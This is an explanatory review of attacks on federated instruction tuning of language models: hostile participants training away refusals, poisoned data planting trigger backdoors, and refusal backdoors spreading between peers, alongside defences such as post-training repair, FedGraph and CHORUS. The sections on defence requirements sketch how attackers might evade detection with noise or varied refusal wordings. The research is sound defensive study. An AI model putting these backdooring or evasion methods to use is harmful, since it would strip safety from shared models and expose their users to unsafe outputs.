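A chat model learns to refuse dangerous requests by training on examples in which an assistant declines them. If several organisations fine-tune such a model together, any of them can train it on examples in which the assistant complies. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten participants, three of them hostile. The finished model gave unsafe answers to most harmful requests, and filters such as Krum barely helped. Unlike the keyboard backdoors, this attack needs no trigger phrase, so it affects everyone who uses the model.

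### Three hostile participants out of ten

The participants trained rank-32 LoRA matrices on top of Llama 2 7B. Each had 500 examples, and the server picked three participants at random in each of 100 rounds. The seven honest participants trained on public conversations between people and chatbots, taken from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The hostile ones trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which they took from a public safety dataset or generated with an open chat model.

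The hostile participants ran the normal training program and didn't scale up their updates, so neither clipping nor sealed hardware like Google's would do much to stop them.

Ye and colleagues then sent the finished models harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for each combination of honest and hostile data:

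| | LMSYS-Chat, public attack data | LMSYS-Chat, generated attack data | WildChat, public attack data | WildChat, generated attack data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Attack, best of six older defences | 27.9 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.2 | 34.3 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| Repair with another model's examples | 84.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 72.5 |
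| Repair with the model's own examples | 72.9 | 72.7 | 57.7 | 62.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a 70% loss of safety, which must be a relative figure because the largest drop in the table is 55 percentage points. The older defences did somewhat better on a cruder measure that only checks for refusal phrases, but their largest gain was 15 points, from 31% to 46%, still far below the 79% without an attack.

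The models were not very safe even without an attack. Ye and colleagues started from the version of Llama 2 that had no chat training, so the model had to learn refusals from the participants' conversations, and the attack mostly prevented this. The model's score on a general helpfulness test hardly changed (4.19 without the attack and 4.14 with it, in the first column), so an ordinary quality check would not have detected the damage.

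### Why the hostile updates look honest

Most honest examples teach a model to answer questions directly and in detail, and so do the hostile ones. Suppose an update has just three entries, which push the model towards detailed answers, towards a subject (positive for medicine, negative for law) and towards refusing dangerous requests:

| Participant | Detailed answers | Subject | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
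| Hospital | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Law firm | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Attacker | 5 | 0 | −2 |

The hospital's and the law firm's updates have a cosine similarity of 0.49, but the attacker's update has a similarity of 0.72 with each of them. A filter that removes the least typical update would therefore remove an honest one. The average of the three updates is (5, 0, 0), so the model learns to answer in detail but learns nothing about refusing.

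Ye and colleagues found much the same in a test with six honest and four hostile participants. The attackers did not stand out as a separate group when updates were compared for similarity, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest participants.

Their main experiments were also unusually difficult for filters. Three of the ten participants were hostile and three participants were picked per round, so the attackers were in the majority in about 18% of rounds. Krum was designed for at least five updates per round if one of them is hostile, and here it had three. But the attack worked about as well with 50 and 100 participants, 30% of them hostile, and Krum did little to stop it there either.

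*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on Llama 3.1 8B. With 20% of participants hostile, the share of safe answers fell from 76% to 21%. With 30% hostile, it fell to 15%, and the best of seven older defences raised it only to 21%. A simple classifier could distinguish the hostile LoRA updates from the honest ones, and using it to reduce the attackers' weight raised the share to 77%.

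This is compatible with the findings of Ye and colleagues, who compared whole updates, where the part common to all clients dominates. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier beforehand on updates labelled as honest or hostile, so it could learn which entries matter, as in the last column of the table above.

### Repairing the model after training

Ye and colleagues proposed a defence in which the server fine-tunes the combined model after the last round, without inspecting individual updates. This takes 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mix of ordinary questions with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The server can take the examples from an existing dataset, have another chat model write them, or have the damaged model write them itself. To generate refusals, the server reminds the model in the prompt that the request is dangerous.

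The repair worked best with examples from another model, which made the attacked model safer than an unattacked one. The repair also raised the safety of an unattacked model from 43% to 75%. It therefore seems to work more by replacing the participants' safety training with the server's than by restoring what the honest participants taught.

The repair appears to preserve what the participants taught the model about other subjects. In a test where the honest participants also had programming examples, the model solved 17.1% of coding problems without an attack, 14.6% after the attack and 17.7% after the repair. Helpfulness stayed about the same in most tests, though it fell from 4.14 to 3.73 in one case where the damaged model wrote its own examples. Ye and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired models also refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

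A hidden trigger would be harder to remove, because repair examples that don't contain it do little to make the model unlearn it. The repair may also do little against the opposite attack, in which hostile participants train the shared model to refuse questions on a topic of their choice. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes this attack and tests it with hostile participants making up 1% to 20% of the federation. More generally, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that defences applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another stage.

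### Poisoned data among honest participants

A consortium in which three of ten members are hostile would be unusual. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a more ordinary situation, in which every participant is honest but some of their data is poisoned. An attacker might publish poisoned examples on a public platform or add them to a crowdsourced dataset, and participants would then unknowingly train on them.

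Zhao and colleagues simulated ten participants fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models to answer trivia questions, using LoRA at rank 4 for 100 rounds. The attacker put a trigger in each poisoned question, either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string of letters, and paired the question with a chosen answer.

When 10% of every participant's examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time. With 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time, and the models answered other questions about as well as before. When only one participant's data was poisoned, also at 10%, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four participants' data poisoned, it worked more than 60% of the time.

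Averaging favours whatever the updates have in common. Suppose each of ten updates contains a push of 0.1 towards the backdoor and a push of 1 in some direction of its own. The ten small pushes agree, so the average still contains 0.1 of the backdoor. The other pushes partly cancel, which leaves about 1/√10, or 0.32. Zhao and colleagues measure this effect with a signal-to-noise ratio:

BSNR = ‖b‖² / ‖Δ − b‖²

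Here Δ is the combined update and b is the part of it that points towards the backdoor. In the example, the ratio is 0.01 for a single update, 0.1 for the average of ten and 10 for the average of 1,000. Real updates also share changes from ordinary training, which don't cancel out in the average, so the ratio would grow more slowly.

A server can't use this ratio to detect an attack, because estimating the backdoor direction requires knowing which participants have poisoned data. Detection also gets harder once the model has learned the backdoor, because its loss on poisoned examples is then close to zero. Those examples hardly affect later updates, which therefore look clean.

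The abstract describes existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but the results are more mixed. Krum and another filter, FreqFed, kept the backdoor's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. They failed once those participants were the majority, because both filters treat the majority's updates as benign.

### The number of poisoned examples or their share?

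The number of poisoned examples may be a better measure of the danger than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. A backdoor took hold in all of them with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

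In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on data that included harmful requests with a trigger word, each answered only with "Sure". The models then often gave harmful answers when the trigger appeared. About 50 of these poisoned examples were enough, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000 examples or 10,000. *FedDetox* (2026) proposes that devices remove toxic text from their own data before training, but a filter that looks for harmful answers would not flag "Sure".

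Both studies trained models centrally. If the pattern carries over to federated training, a larger federation won't weaken the attack. With 250 poisoned examples spread over 1,000 hospitals, a quarter of the hospitals might have one each, and few would notice it.

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because with a fixed amount of data the two rise together. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples for the attack to work. Spreading the examples across participants might therefore be less effective in federated learning, where participants train in parallel and the server averages the results. On the other hand, participants train on the same data in many rounds. In the trivia experiments, they could train on each poisoned example up to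 100 times, while Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning used each one once.

### FedGraph looks for participants who agree too much

*FedGraph* relies on similarity between updates rather than on how unusual each one is. Attackers with a common goal tend to send similar updates, while honest participants' updates vary with their data.

In each round, the server computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates and links two participants if their updates' similarity is above 0.8. It then describes each participant by three numbers: how many links they have, how often they lie on the shortest path between two others, and how close they are to everyone else. A clustering algorithm looks for a group that contains more than half of the participants and gives everyone outside it zero weight.

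In one example from the paper, the four attackers are linked to one another and the six honest participants have no links. In another, the honest participants form a linked group of their own. The method works in both cases because the honest majority has similar numbers, whether or not its members are linked.

The experiments had ten participants, up to four of them hostile, and used LoRA at rank 32 to fine-tune three models with about 7 billion parameters each. For backdoors that make a Llama model insult its users, the filter caught 95.5% of hostile updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. These backdoors worked 44% to 92% of the time under plain averaging and never worked with the filter.

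Attack success exceeded 10% in some tests, contrary to the abstract's claim. Some backdoors that unlock harmful answers still worked 18% to 21% of the time, and two that make the model refuse ordinary requests worked 15% and 18% of the time. With three attackers, one backdoor worked 34% of the time with the filter and 31% without it.

The results for ordinary writing quality are also puzzling. Perplexity, which is lower for better models, was 353 with *FedGraph* and over 250,000 with plain averaging. Both values are very poor for a chat model, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the filter keeps the model useful.

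### Neighbours that test each other's models

In federations without a server, each participant sends its LoRA matrices to a few neighbours and averages those it receives with its own, which lets a backdoor spread from neighbour to neighbour. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 participants with three neighbours each. One attacker trained its model to refuse any request that contained the word "BadMagic". After 24 rounds, its neighbours' models refused 48% to 63% of such requests, although they had never trained on a poisoned example.

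Their defence, CHORUS, tests how a neighbour's model behaves. The receiver prompts the model with a few examples, including one in which an assistant refuses an instruction containing an arbitrary word, such as "Placid". It then gives the model a new instruction with the same word. Backdoored models copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even though "Placid" isn't the attacker's trigger. All receivers of the same model share their results and reject it if most of them saw refusals in more than a quarter of their prompts.

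A further test looks for a memorised refusal. The receivers first prompt the model in ways that tend to bring out the attacker's sentence. Each receiver then measures how much likelier the model is to produce this sentence, y, when the prompt already contains it:

M = average of [log P(y | prompt with y) − log P(y | prompt without y)]

The logarithms are per token, so long and short sentences are comparable. A clean model becomes much more likely to produce y after exposure to it. A backdoored model has already memorised y, so further exposure changes the probability little. In one case, M was 1.07 for the receiver's own model and −0.08 for the attacker's. CHORUS rejects a model if the ratio of its M to the receiver's is below 0.1.

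With both tests, the participants rejected every model the attacker sent, and the attacker's neighbours' models refused at most 2.2% of requests containing the trigger. The participants wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest models. Training took three to four times as long, but the participants exchanged only about 400 extra bytes per update. The threshold of 0.1 leaves little room for unusual honest participants, since the lowest ratio for any honest participant in these experiments was 0.11.

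CHORUS covers only backdoors that cause refusals. Ye and colleagues' attack makes a model refuse too little, which neither test looks for.

### What the defences need

| Defence | Must someone see individual updates? | Data the defender needs | An attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair by Ye and colleagues | No | 1,000 examples, which a model can write | Not tested |
| Classifier by Tao and colleagues | Yes, the server | Updates labelled honest or hostile | Could probably supply false evidence |
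| *FedGraph* | Yes, the server | None | Tested only with fewer attackers or less poison |
| CHORUS by Biswas and colleagues | Yes, the neighbours | 160 private examples per participant | Failed in one run, knowing one of the two tests |

Only the repair works with secure aggregation, which hides the updates that the other three defences inspect. To use any of those three, a consortium has to let the server or the neighbours see each member's LoRA updates, and accept some risk that whoever sees the updates will recover text from them.

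The classifier depends partly on the attacker's cooperation. In one version, each participant trains an extra set of LoRA matrices only for inspection. A hostile participant could train this set on clean data and the real set on poisoned data. Two other versions stop updating their classifications after the early rounds, so an attacker could behave honestly in those rounds and start poisoning later.

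Attackers could probably also evade *FedGraph* by adding random noise to their updates. If two attackers start with identical updates of length 1 and each adds its own noise of length s, the similarity of their updates falls to about 1/(1 + s²). Noise of length 0.6 would lower it to 0.74, below the 0.8 needed for a link, so the attackers would appear unlinked. This would help them whenever the honest participants are unlinked too. Averaging the updates would partly cancel the noise but not the backdoor.

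Biswas and colleagues trained an attacker against their refusal test. By round 15, this attacker's model would have passed that test, but the test for memorised sentences still rejected it. An attacker who trained the model to refuse in many different wordings might also pass the memorisation test, since there would be no single memorised sentence to find.

*FedGraph* and CHORUS also assume an honest majority, among all participants or among each participant's neighbours. Poisoned data spread through a popular dataset could break this assumption even if no participant is hostile.

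### How far these tests are from phones

Most of these experiments simulated 10 to 16 participants, and Ye and colleagues' largest test had 100. Gboard, by comparison, uses 6,500 phones per round. An attacker would need nearly a million phones to control 30% of Gboard's German phones.

The models are also hundreds of times larger than those phones can train, and LoRA doesn't fully make up for their size. In the *FedGraph* experiments, the LoRA matrices alone had 16.8 million parameters. The frozen Llama 2 7B takes up about 7 gigabytes even when compressed to one byte per parameter, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

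A consortium of ten hospitals is much closer to these tests, although it is more likely to have one compromised hospital than three or four. With one attacker, *FedGraph* caught only 30% to 40% of the hostile updates. The attack was also weaker. Without any filter, the backdoors worked about 10% of the time on average.
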